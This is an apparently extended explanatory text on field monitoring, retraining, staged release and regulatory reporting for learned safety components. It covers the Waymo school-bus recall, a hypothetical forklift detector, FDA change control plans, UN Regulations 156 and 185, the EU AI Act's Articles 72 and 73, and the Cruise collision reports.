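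Several parties noticed the problem separately. Waymo's field monitoring found an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. On the same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus while children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report on that video. It knew of only this incident but thought there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Meanwhile, the Austin district was finding violations on its own cameras.

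According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo first explained the Atlanta event by saying that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign from its position. That may be correct for that event, but a reviewer who accepted it as the whole explanation would have had no reason to examine the August release.

Waymo's engineers identified the unwanted behaviour in October, while analysing why such events had become more frequent. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which the company filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall only documented the correction, since every car already had it. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

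The district's count was higher. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. They are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

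Later violations are better evidence of whether the correction worked. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. That was five more in about five school weeks, when the old rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the figures do not show whether the correction helped. In early December, Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses, and two or three more violations followed.

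The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, examined one of the January events. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

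This event had a different cause from the one in the recall, and correcting the car's predictions could not have prevented it. NHTSA was right to define the incidents it wanted to know about by what the car did near the bus, because a search for the software defect alone would have missed this one. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, despite the School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant made a mistake, but investigators still have to establish what the assistant could see and why one wrong answer was enough for the car to pass the bus.

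On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Austin knew of 16 violations by 18 November 2025, presumably nearly all from before the correction was complete. If the total includes them, about as many more must have happened afterwards, which would put it above 30.

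Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). At the autumn 2025 rate, Austin would have had 30 violations in about 20 school weeks, so Waymo's statement, if accurate, suggests a real improvement there. It is less informative about other places. Many districts have no cameras on their buses, so Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the known cases are only a small share of the total.

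Waymo also maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. The district had sent more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that number. Whether this supports Waymo's claim depends on its cars' share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, which Waymo may know but has not made public. If the share was 0.1%, Waymo cars were nearly three times as likely as the average driver to pass the bus, but if it was 1%, they were less than a third as likely.

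The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo disagreed. It restricted its cars more readily for two other hazards in 2026, limiting where and when they drove while its engineers were still working on corrections. It tightened the cars' weather limits after finding that on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars might enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice.

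### Whether the public become test subjects

The school district's lawyers wrote that they could not let Waymo keep endangering students "while it attempts to implement a fix." The same complaint applies to any company that finds hazards by watching its product in use, because it exposes people, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part, to those hazards before it finds them.

Developers can reply that some hazards appear only in use. Nobody thought of the kneeling technician and the film, and a longer test in the same test hall would not have revealed them. Delaying release also leaves people at greater risk if the system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have a twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

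The reply is strong for the film but much weaker for the buses. The rule that cars must stop for a school bus was well known. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so lack of experience was not the problem, and the behaviour in the recall came from a later release. Replaying recorded bus encounters through the new software might have revealed the fault before any child was exposed to it. The remote assistant's mistake would have been harder to catch in advance, though the company could also have tested assistants with recordings of buses.

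A company can answer much of the objection by limiting how many people a new version reaches. Suppose an update to the forklifts' detector makes it miss one person in 1,000. On all 200 trucks, it would miss about 83 people in the first month. On ten trucks, it would miss about four, and the chance of at least one miss would still be 98%. If those ten trucks travel at 1 m/s, they need only 0.75 metres to stop, so a late detection is less likely to injure anyone. A limited release works only if something other than the detector records the misses. It will not reveal a fault that occurs once in a million encounters, so some risk remains for the people who meet the full fleet.

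For public roads, the limit should depend on the hazard. A new version could stay away from school buses, or carry a safety driver, until it had encountered 3,000 stopped buses without trying to pass one. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that it would try to pass fewer than one in 1,000. The company should also commit in advance to a condition for stopping, such as a second violation after it says it has fixed the problem, and let an outsider check the count.

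Consent is another reason for stricter limits on the road than in the warehouse. The forklift company can tell its workers about a trial, train them and give them a say in where it takes place, which nobody can do for every child who gets off a bus. Waymo's overall safety record is a reason not to withdraw its cars altogether, but the district had asked only for a pause of about eight hours a day.

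## Correcting, retraining and re-approving a system in service

Once the forklift company knows that its detector misses people who kneel behind reflective film, it has to decide how to operate the trucks the next morning. A better detector may be months away. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out that correcting a learned component can mean collecting new data, retraining the model and verifying it again, which takes far more time and money than rewriting code.

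### Choosing a countermeasure

The company has five options. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Countermeasure | What it means for the film | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the fleet | All 200 trucks park | Minutes | People move the pallets with ordinary forklifts, which also injure people |
| Narrow the operating domain | No truck enters an aisle while someone is repairing a rack there | One day | Staff have to close the aisle every time |
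| Add a protective measure | A second laser scanner, low enough to detect a kneeling person | Weeks | The scanner may stop the truck for every dropped box |
| Retrain the detector | More training images of people behind film | Four months | The new detector may be worse at something else |
| Accept the risk | A written explanation of why it is tolerable | One day | It is tempting because it costs nothing |

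The choice depends mainly on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and how sure the engineers are of the cause. Severity is high here because a kneeling person cannot easily jump clear of a loaded truck. In the staged tests, the detector found only 3 of 50 dummies kneeling behind film. If someone kneels behind film in a truck's path once a month, the detector would miss about 11 people a year, against a SIL 2 limit of about one.

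Closing aisles right away, even imperfectly, is much better than waiting months for a perfect detector. If the trucks carry on as before during four months of retraining, they can be expected to miss nearly four people. If the company starts closing aisles the next day, the chance of a miss before the closures begin is about 3%. Even if staff forget to close the aisle one time in ten, the expected number of misses over the four months is only 0.4.

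A restriction also needs less evidence than a new model, because a mistaken restriction usually just wastes time, whereas a mistake in retraining can injure someone. But restrictions can sometimes create hazards too. For example, trucks that avoid one aisle may crowd the next, where more people are walking, so someone should still check where the traffic will go.

When engineers are unsure of the cause, the restriction should be wider. If there is a 30% chance that something other than the film explains the misses, closing only the aisles with film leaves a 30% chance that the hazard continues. A lower speed limit for the whole fleet would help if the detector is responding late, whatever the cause, but not if it is missing people altogether. The company can start with a broad restriction and narrow it as the diagnosis improves. The first cause found may also not be the only one. Waymo's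 school-bus correction, for example, could not prevent a remote assistant's wrong answer.

Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when the harm could be severe and nobody knows which restriction would prevent it. The second scanner has the advantage of not depending on the detector, but it is a new part of the safety system and needs its own analysis. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld warn that adding such mechanisms only after a model's weakness appears puts road users at risk, and the same applies in a warehouse.

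Accepting the risk can be right when no countermeasure would help much, as when people step out from behind a rack too close for any truck to stop. Whoever accepts the risk should record their name and reasons, and the acceptance should expire on a set date or when the number of events passes a set limit. Otherwise a temporary acceptance can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A restriction also needs a written condition for lifting it, because a busy manager will eventually lift it even if no condition has been set.

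### Why retraining can damage other behaviour

Data that developers add to reduce one risk can make a model worse at handling another, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) process every image. Training reduces the average error over the images used, so a large gain on common scenes can outweigh a loss on rare ones. If developers train only on the new images, the model can become much worse at what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old and new images reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

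Jadhav and colleagues measured such a loss in their robot monitor. Adjusting only the monitor's last layer lowered its score on the original task from 0.62 to 0.56, halving its advantage over guessing. Retraining a detector in full can change it in many more ways.

Overall accuracy can hide such a loss. Suppose the forklift company runs both detectors on the same 10,000 test scenes, and the old one misses 200 people while the new one misses 150. The new detector found 90 people the old one had missed, but missed 40 the old one had found. If 30 of those 40 were crouching, and the test contained 500 crouching people, the new detector's detection rate for crouching people could be up to six percentage points lower, even though it finds more people behind film. The company should therefore compare results scene by scene and examine each scene that the old detector got right and the new one got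 wrong.

### Making a safe update

The work starts with an impact analysis, which identifies everything that relies on the detector. For the forklifts, this includes the monitor that compares the network's internal values with stored ones, the performance claims in the safety case, and the limits on late stops. The analysis should come before retraining because it determines which tests the company must repeat.

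Developers then have to keep new data for retraining separate from new data for testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) that developers have no access to the test data, and that the test data generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The forklift company could reserve the images from two of its warehouses for testing.

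Reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable, even if the set is well guarded. If developers train 20 versions that each find 90% of people, test them all on the same 500 scenes, and keep the one with the best score, that score will be about 92.5% by luck alone. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias. The simplest way is to keep a second test set and use it only once, on the version already chosen.

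The tests should include a set of scenes for every hazard found so far, each with its own pass mark. For older hazards, the usual aim is to show that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a small margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. When both versions run on the same scenes, the approximate number of scenes needed is

*n* = 6.2 × *p* / *m*²

Here *p* is the share of scenes on which one version is right and the other wrong, and *m* is the margin. The factor 6.2 gives a 5% risk of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. If the versions disagree on 2% of scenes and the margin is one percentage point, the company needs about 1,200 scenes for each hazard. Halving the margin raises this to about 5,000. Many companies will not have that many recordings of crouching people and will have to stage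 some.

Even a small margin lets losses add up if each version is compared only with the one before it. Ten releases that each lose one percentage point would all pass, but the detector would end up ten points worse. FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

Next, the company can install the new detector without connecting it to the brakes, an arrangement often called shadow mode. The old detector still controls the truck, and the truck records every scene on which the two disagree. Across the fleet, this gives about 80,000 hours of comparison a month without exposing anyone to the new detector's mistakes. The comparison will not reveal people whom both detectors miss, and each truck needs enough computing power to run both without reacting more slowly.

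After that, the company releases the new version in stages, to a few trucks at a time. Ten trucks run for about 4,200 hours a month, and the limit set by the safety performance indicator is an average of 0.8 late stops over that time. If the company halts the release after four late stops in the month, a version that is no worse than the limit has about a 1% chance of being halted needlessly. A version with five times the allowed rate would be halted in 60% of cases, and one with ten times the rate in 97%. A version with double the rate would usually pass, so the company needs a larger second stage, such as 50 trucks, before it updates the rest. The trucks in each stage should work in the same aisles and weeks as those with the old version, so that a busy season affects both groups equally.

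Roll-back means returning to the previous version. Each truck should store that version with its monitor settings, because nobody has tested the old detector with the new monitor. The company should decide beforehand what triggers a roll-back and who may order it, and rehearse it on a few trucks. Roll-back also brings back the old weakness. If the company opened the aisles when the new detector was installed, it has to close them again before the old one is restored.

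Finally, someone with the authority to refuse has to approve the version and the revised safety case. Software can enforce part of this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes release systems that automatically block a model if it misses a safety threshold or if its origin cannot be verified. The paper reviews 44 studies of such controls and related tools, and finds that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic production. An automatic block is still useful for a forklift because it prevents an engineer from skipping a test, but it does not detect when a test is missing from the list.

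### Predetermined change control plans

Under US law, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Getting one each time would be slow for a model that needs retraining several times a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. If the maker follows the plan, it can make the changes described there without another application.

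According to FDA, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the maker expects to update the device, whether updates are automatic, and whether every device receives the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and install each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
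- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies the software detects stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot add that claim under the plan and needs a new authorisation. In another example, the maker may extend software that analyses skin lesions to new smartphones whose cameras meet the planned specification, but not to heat-sensing cameras.

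A similar plan for the forklifts might allow retraining for new kinds of pallet wrap. It could require the new detector to find at least 95% of kneeling dummies staged behind the wrap, with the detection rate for any earlier hazard falling by no more than one percentage point. The plan would not cover raising the trucks' speed.

The plan's most valuable feature is that the maker commits to the criteria before seeing the results. If a change fails them, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The one exception allows a new test if an analysis shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a test file was corrupted, but a maker under pressure could find such a cause after every bad result. An assessor should therefore ask how often the maker has used the exception.

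FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes unlawful to sell, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. To guard against gradual decline from one product to the next, a maker that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one must use the version FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan. Roll-back appears only as one of many example questions in an appendix to the guidance.

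FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts. FDA has also drafted guidance that would extend such plans to devices without AI.

Uptake of these plans was modest in 2024, before most makers had seen the final guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised that year. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, including 15 in radiology. A maker with a plan may not have used it.

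*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports the requirements for updating Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set, and the developers had to check that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. A similar check on subgroups would catch the forklifts' problem with crouching people.

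### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles, including the vans with the automatic braking system but not the forklifts. Approval under this regulation depends largely on how the manufacturer manages updates in general, whereas FDA reviews particular future changes. The authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system and issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years and which the authority can withdraw. According to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's vehicle approval authority, the audit includes interviews with the people involved. The regulation has applied to new vehicle types in the European Union since July 2022 if the manufacturer's updates affect approved characteristics after registration.

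*UN Regulation No. 156*, cited here from Glama's unofficial copy of the 2021 text, requires the manufacturer to identify the vehicles that will receive each update and confirm that their hardware and software are compatible with it. The manufacturer must also check which other systems depend on the updated one, and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. If the van manufacturer retrains the detector that the braking system relies on, the earlier results may well no longer cover the van, and the update may then need an extension of the approval or a new one.

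An over-the-air update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails. The manufacturer must prevent driving during the installation if it could be unsafe. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This last requirement covers an update interrupted by a lost connection, but apparently not one that installs correctly and leaves the vehicle detecting fewer pedestrians.

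| | Predetermined change control plan | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority reviews | Specific future changes to one device | The manufacturer's update process and its use on a vehicle type |
| Evidence for each update | Results that meet criteria agreed in advance | A record that the update passed verification and validation |
| Comparison with earlier versions | With the original and the latest version | Configuration before and after, but no performance comparison |
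| When something goes wrong | A change that fails its tests stays out | A failed installation leads to the old version or a safe state |
| When the maker needs further approval | For a significant change outside the plan | When the update affects the basis of an approval |

For a learned component, the plan is stronger than the regulation because it deals with what the new model does. The regulation is better at establishing which software each vehicle runs, using identification numbers that link the software to the vehicle's approvals. Investigators need this information to trace a cluster of accidents to an update. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) summarises a proposal to update the rules for these numbers, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) states that the amendments became binding on 4 June 2026. The summary does not mention the performance of retrained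 models.

### Learning during operation

In the approaches described so far, developers retrain a model away from the trucks, test it, and install it as a new fixed version. A model that learns during operation changes its weights while the truck is working, so after a month the company might have 200 slightly different detectors, all untested. Each truck's operating record would be evidence only for its own detector. By the rule of three, a truck running 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years without a dangerous failure to show that it meets the SIL 2 limit, and even then only if its detector had stopped changing.

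Retraining a truck's detector on its own detections also reinforces its mistakes. Every kneeling person it misses is labelled as an empty aisle, so the retrained detector gives the wrong result with more confidence, and a monitor that checks confidence is even less likely to flag it.

TR 5469's example classification allows a system to keep learning in service only where the AI has no influence on a safety function. UN Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, which fits poorly with weights that change a little every hour. The FDA, by contrast, is willing to consider plans in which software installs changes automatically or devices adapt to a particular hospital or patient, and it suggests that makers set limits on the range of automatic updates. In practice, makers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*,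 which proposes a system for overseeing adaptive medical AI.

Limiting the range within which a system can adjust itself is the most promising idea for a safety function, provided the range is small enough to test. The forklift company might let each truck adjust a single brightness correction between 0.8 and 1.2. Engineers could test the detector at both ends and at many points between before release, so the truck would never use a setting far from one they had tested. They could not test millions of weights this way if all of them could change at once.

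### How often to update

Fast updates shorten the time that a known weakness endangers people. But every update may introduce a new fault, and it weakens the evidence from earlier tests and service hours because that evidence was collected on the previous model. Which consideration matters more depends on the size of these risks.

Suppose the forklift company could fix the film problem with an extra release six weeks before the next scheduled one. If the aisles stay open, this would prevent about 1.4 misses. But if one release in fifty contains a fault like the one in the earlier example, which caused about 83 misses in a month across the fleet, the extra release would also add about 1.7 expected misses. Waiting is then slightly better. If staff are already closing the aisles nine times in ten, the early release would prevent only 0.14 misses, and waiting is clearly better.

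A staged release, with only ten trucks running the new version in the first month, reduces the expected harm from a new fault to 0.08 misses. The other trucks get the correction a month later, so without a restriction the early release prevents about 0.5 misses, which is still worthwhile. This result depends heavily on the figure of one in fifty, and a company can estimate its own figure from the releases it has had to withdraw.

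This calculation leaves out faults that are too rare to appear in a trial on ten trucks but common enough to use up the SIL 2 limit. A company that releases every week could accumulate several such faults without noticing, which is a good reason to combine small corrections into fewer releases.

After an update, the earlier records for the brakes, the laser scanner and the speed limits remain valid if the new detector leaves those parts unchanged and places no new demands on them. A company that wants to update its model often should therefore put as much of the protection as it can in parts that stay the same. It can also let the safety manager order a restriction or a roll-back within the hour, while still putting every new detector, however urgent, through the full set of tests.

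## Reporting to authorities and dividing the duties

ISO cannot make a manufacturer keep reviewing its field data. A law can make this work binding by referring to a standard, or it can impose the duty itself and leave the methods to standards. The United Nations rules on automated driving and the EU's AI Act roughly follow the second approach.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is a simple example of a direct duty. It binds only the companies that NHTSA has served with it. According to a Federal Register notice from May 2026, they must report certain crashes within five days of learning of them if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds before the crash. They report other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems monthly. The order does not require a company to look for near misses or to have a safety case that its crash reports could contradict.

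### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common rules for road vehicles, adopted two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Both texts concern systems that do all the driving, so they would cover a driverless version of the van but not the van with a driver or the forklifts.

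A manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures for managing safety from design to retirement. It also needs a safety case for the driving system, a process for monitoring vehicles in service, and an on-board recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Field data therefore matter more here than under a conventional braking regulation, which a car passes by stopping within the permitted distance.

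The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, both object that the January draft doesn't specify how to measure this, though they disagree about much else in it. The law firm Sidley likewise found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer therefore chooses most of its own thresholds, as under UL 4600, and the authority has to judge both the thresholds and the results.

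### Which occurrences a manufacturer must report

The January draft has three kinds of report, which Consumer Reports describes as timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports on broader trends. This description ranks them by urgency but does not include deadlines in days. The periodic reports are the closest to what engineers mean by field monitoring, because they can show a trend before anyone is hurt.

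The draft's thresholds for an occurrence include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a vehicle to be towed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that an automated car may need a tow truck after a light knock to one sensor. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's order. These are fair examples, but a low threshold does little harm if the authority can sort the reports by severity, while a higher one would keep some reports from reaching the authority at all.

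A more serious gap concerns what the vehicle does after something goes wrong. A manufacturer must report when a vehicle fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside, when one was necessary. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE International pointed out that the text did not require a report under this heading if the vehicle reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or if conflicts occurred on the way (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal). For example, a driverless van that stops across a cycle lane has reached the condition, so the authority may never hear of it unless the van also causes an injury or meets another reporting criterion.

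Crash counts also need to be compared with miles driven. Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven with the system engaged, and for each report to state whether the vehicle had left its operating domain and whether a remote assistant was involved. Reporting remote assistance seems useful, since one of the violations in Waymo's school-bus case followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

### What authorities may do, and from when

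The authority audits the safety management system and assesses the safety case. Under the January draft, each country could also choose to run its own tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft sets neither the frequency of audits nor the auditors' qualifications, and says that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in such depth. Carmakers have an interest in saying so, but the objection needs an answer, because an authority that can't understand a safety case won't notice when a crash report contradicts it.

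A country that grants an approval also has more authority than the countries that accept it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Suppose Germany approves the driverless van and it then passes too close to cyclists in Spain. The underlying 1958 agreement lets Spain act against vehicles that do not conform to the approved type. But a van with a functional insufficiency may still conform to that type, so Spain would probably have to persuade Germany first.

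Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation would be adopted and take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a period of about one month, which does not match this procedure.

The global regulation is in the UN's registry, but it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United States is so far only collecting comments for voluntary guidance, until 31 July 2027, but that China has a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

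The committee is still working on how to apply its rules. It expects a vote on a guidance document in March 2027, and final drafts of amendments are due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan has raised the problem that accidents involving end-to-end driving systems are hard to trace to a root cause, so a manufacturer can report one on time without being able to explain it.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

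The AI Act puts its main monitoring duties on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system or sells it under its own name. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Act sets no review interval or minimum amount of data. The Commission was supposed to supply a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but in November 2025 it proposed guidance instead.

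Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. In practice, a company that wants to roll back a detector within the hour should first save a copy of the faulty version and its settings.

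An incident counts as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as death, serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The forklift that passed within a hand's width of the kneeling technician harmed nobody, so Article 73 would not require a report. Such an event belongs in the monitoring plan, where an authority will see it only on request.

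Article 73 would not apply to that forklift anyway. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on amendments that remove machinery from the Act's direct application and leave the Commission to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Road vehicles were never directly covered. When the EU revises its vehicle-approval rules, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, but these don't include Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. The amendments also postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and until those rules apply, the two articles apply to almost nothing.

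| Learned component | Where its monitoring duties come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety shut-off in a gas network | AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a lift | AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2028 |
| The forklifts' person detector | Machinery Regulation, with requirements for AI to follow | 20 January 2027 for the regulation itself |
| Driving system of the driverless van | Vehicle-approval law, including UN Regulation 185 | About 30 January 2027 for Regulation 185 |

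The EU has approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Their recitals, on EUR-Lex, call for a safety management system and for documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk during its lifetime.

Companies under the AI Act were meant to have harmonised standards to follow. If a provider conforms to a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, which was a main reason for the postponement. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025 and covers monitoring as one of a provider's processes. Even a finished standard will help less with monitoring than with other duties, because the Act attaches the presumption to the technical requirements for the system and not to Article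 72. A provider could follow the standard closely and still have to convince an authority that its monitoring is good enough.

### Who holds which duty and which data

The law usually makes one company responsible for reporting, even though several companies hold the evidence. The AI Act requires an operator, which it calls a deployer, to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authority about serious incidents. A component supplier must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The table divides the duties the same way for the vans and the forklifts, whichever law covers them.

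| Party | Main duty | Data it holds | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component supplier | Supply information, mostly under contract | Training images, test results, model versions | What happened in the street or the warehouse |
| Manufacturer | Monitor, keep the safety case valid, report | Fleet records and software versions | Local changes, and injuries that come to light later |
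| Operator | Follow the limits, record and pass on incidents | Site conditions, staff reports, accident records | Whether other sites have the same problem |
| Authority | Audit, compare companies, order restrictions | Reports from many manufacturers | Events that nobody reported |

Safety information is most likely to get lost at the supplier. If the van manufacturer finds that reflective roadwork signs confuse its version of the detector, the forklift company should hear about it, because its pallets are wrapped in reflective film. But the finding may be confidential, and the supplier may have no duty to pass it on. A contract can easily solve this by requiring the supplier to warn every customer about a new triggering condition without naming the customer who found it.

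Suppliers also have objections. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that manufacturers often can't see far down their supply chains, that some suppliers are outside the authority's jurisdiction, and that the documents would reveal trade secrets. Britain's transport authorities have raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then have one independent audit instead of a new assessment for each vehicle type. Their paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists difficulties including requirements that are hard to split, suppliers that withhold information, and unclear legal responsibility. If the detector misses someone because the carmaker mounted the camera too low, the supplier and the carmaker could blame each other. Separate approval therefore makes sense only if one of them stays responsible for explaining the whole event.

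The operator of a driverless fleet also needs a direct duty to report. It employs the remote assistants, cleans the sensors and chooses the routes, and the manufacturer may learn of these activities late or not at all. NHTSA's order addresses this by covering vehicles that a reporting company operates as well as those it makes.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. With the woman trapped underneath, the car drove on for about six metres and reached more than 7 mph.

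Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA within one day, as the rules then required, but left out the dragging. It left it out again in the follow-up report ten days after the crash, although many people at Cruise had known about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. That day, Cruise staff met several authorities and tried to show them the video. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first heard about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

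The reports were on time, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. NHTSA depended on a written summary by Cruise, the company with the most to lose from it, and Cruise benefited from ending the summary at the first collision, which a human driver had caused. If Cruise had been required to state on the form whether the vehicle moved after the collision, it would have had to disclose the dragging or lie. It would have been even better to have a copy of the recording, from well before the impact until someone switched the car off, sent automatically with the first report.

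The dragging would also be easy to miss under the SAE reading of the UN text, because a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition by pulling over. The injury would make the crash reportable, but whoever reported it could truthfully write that the car had then reached the roadside.

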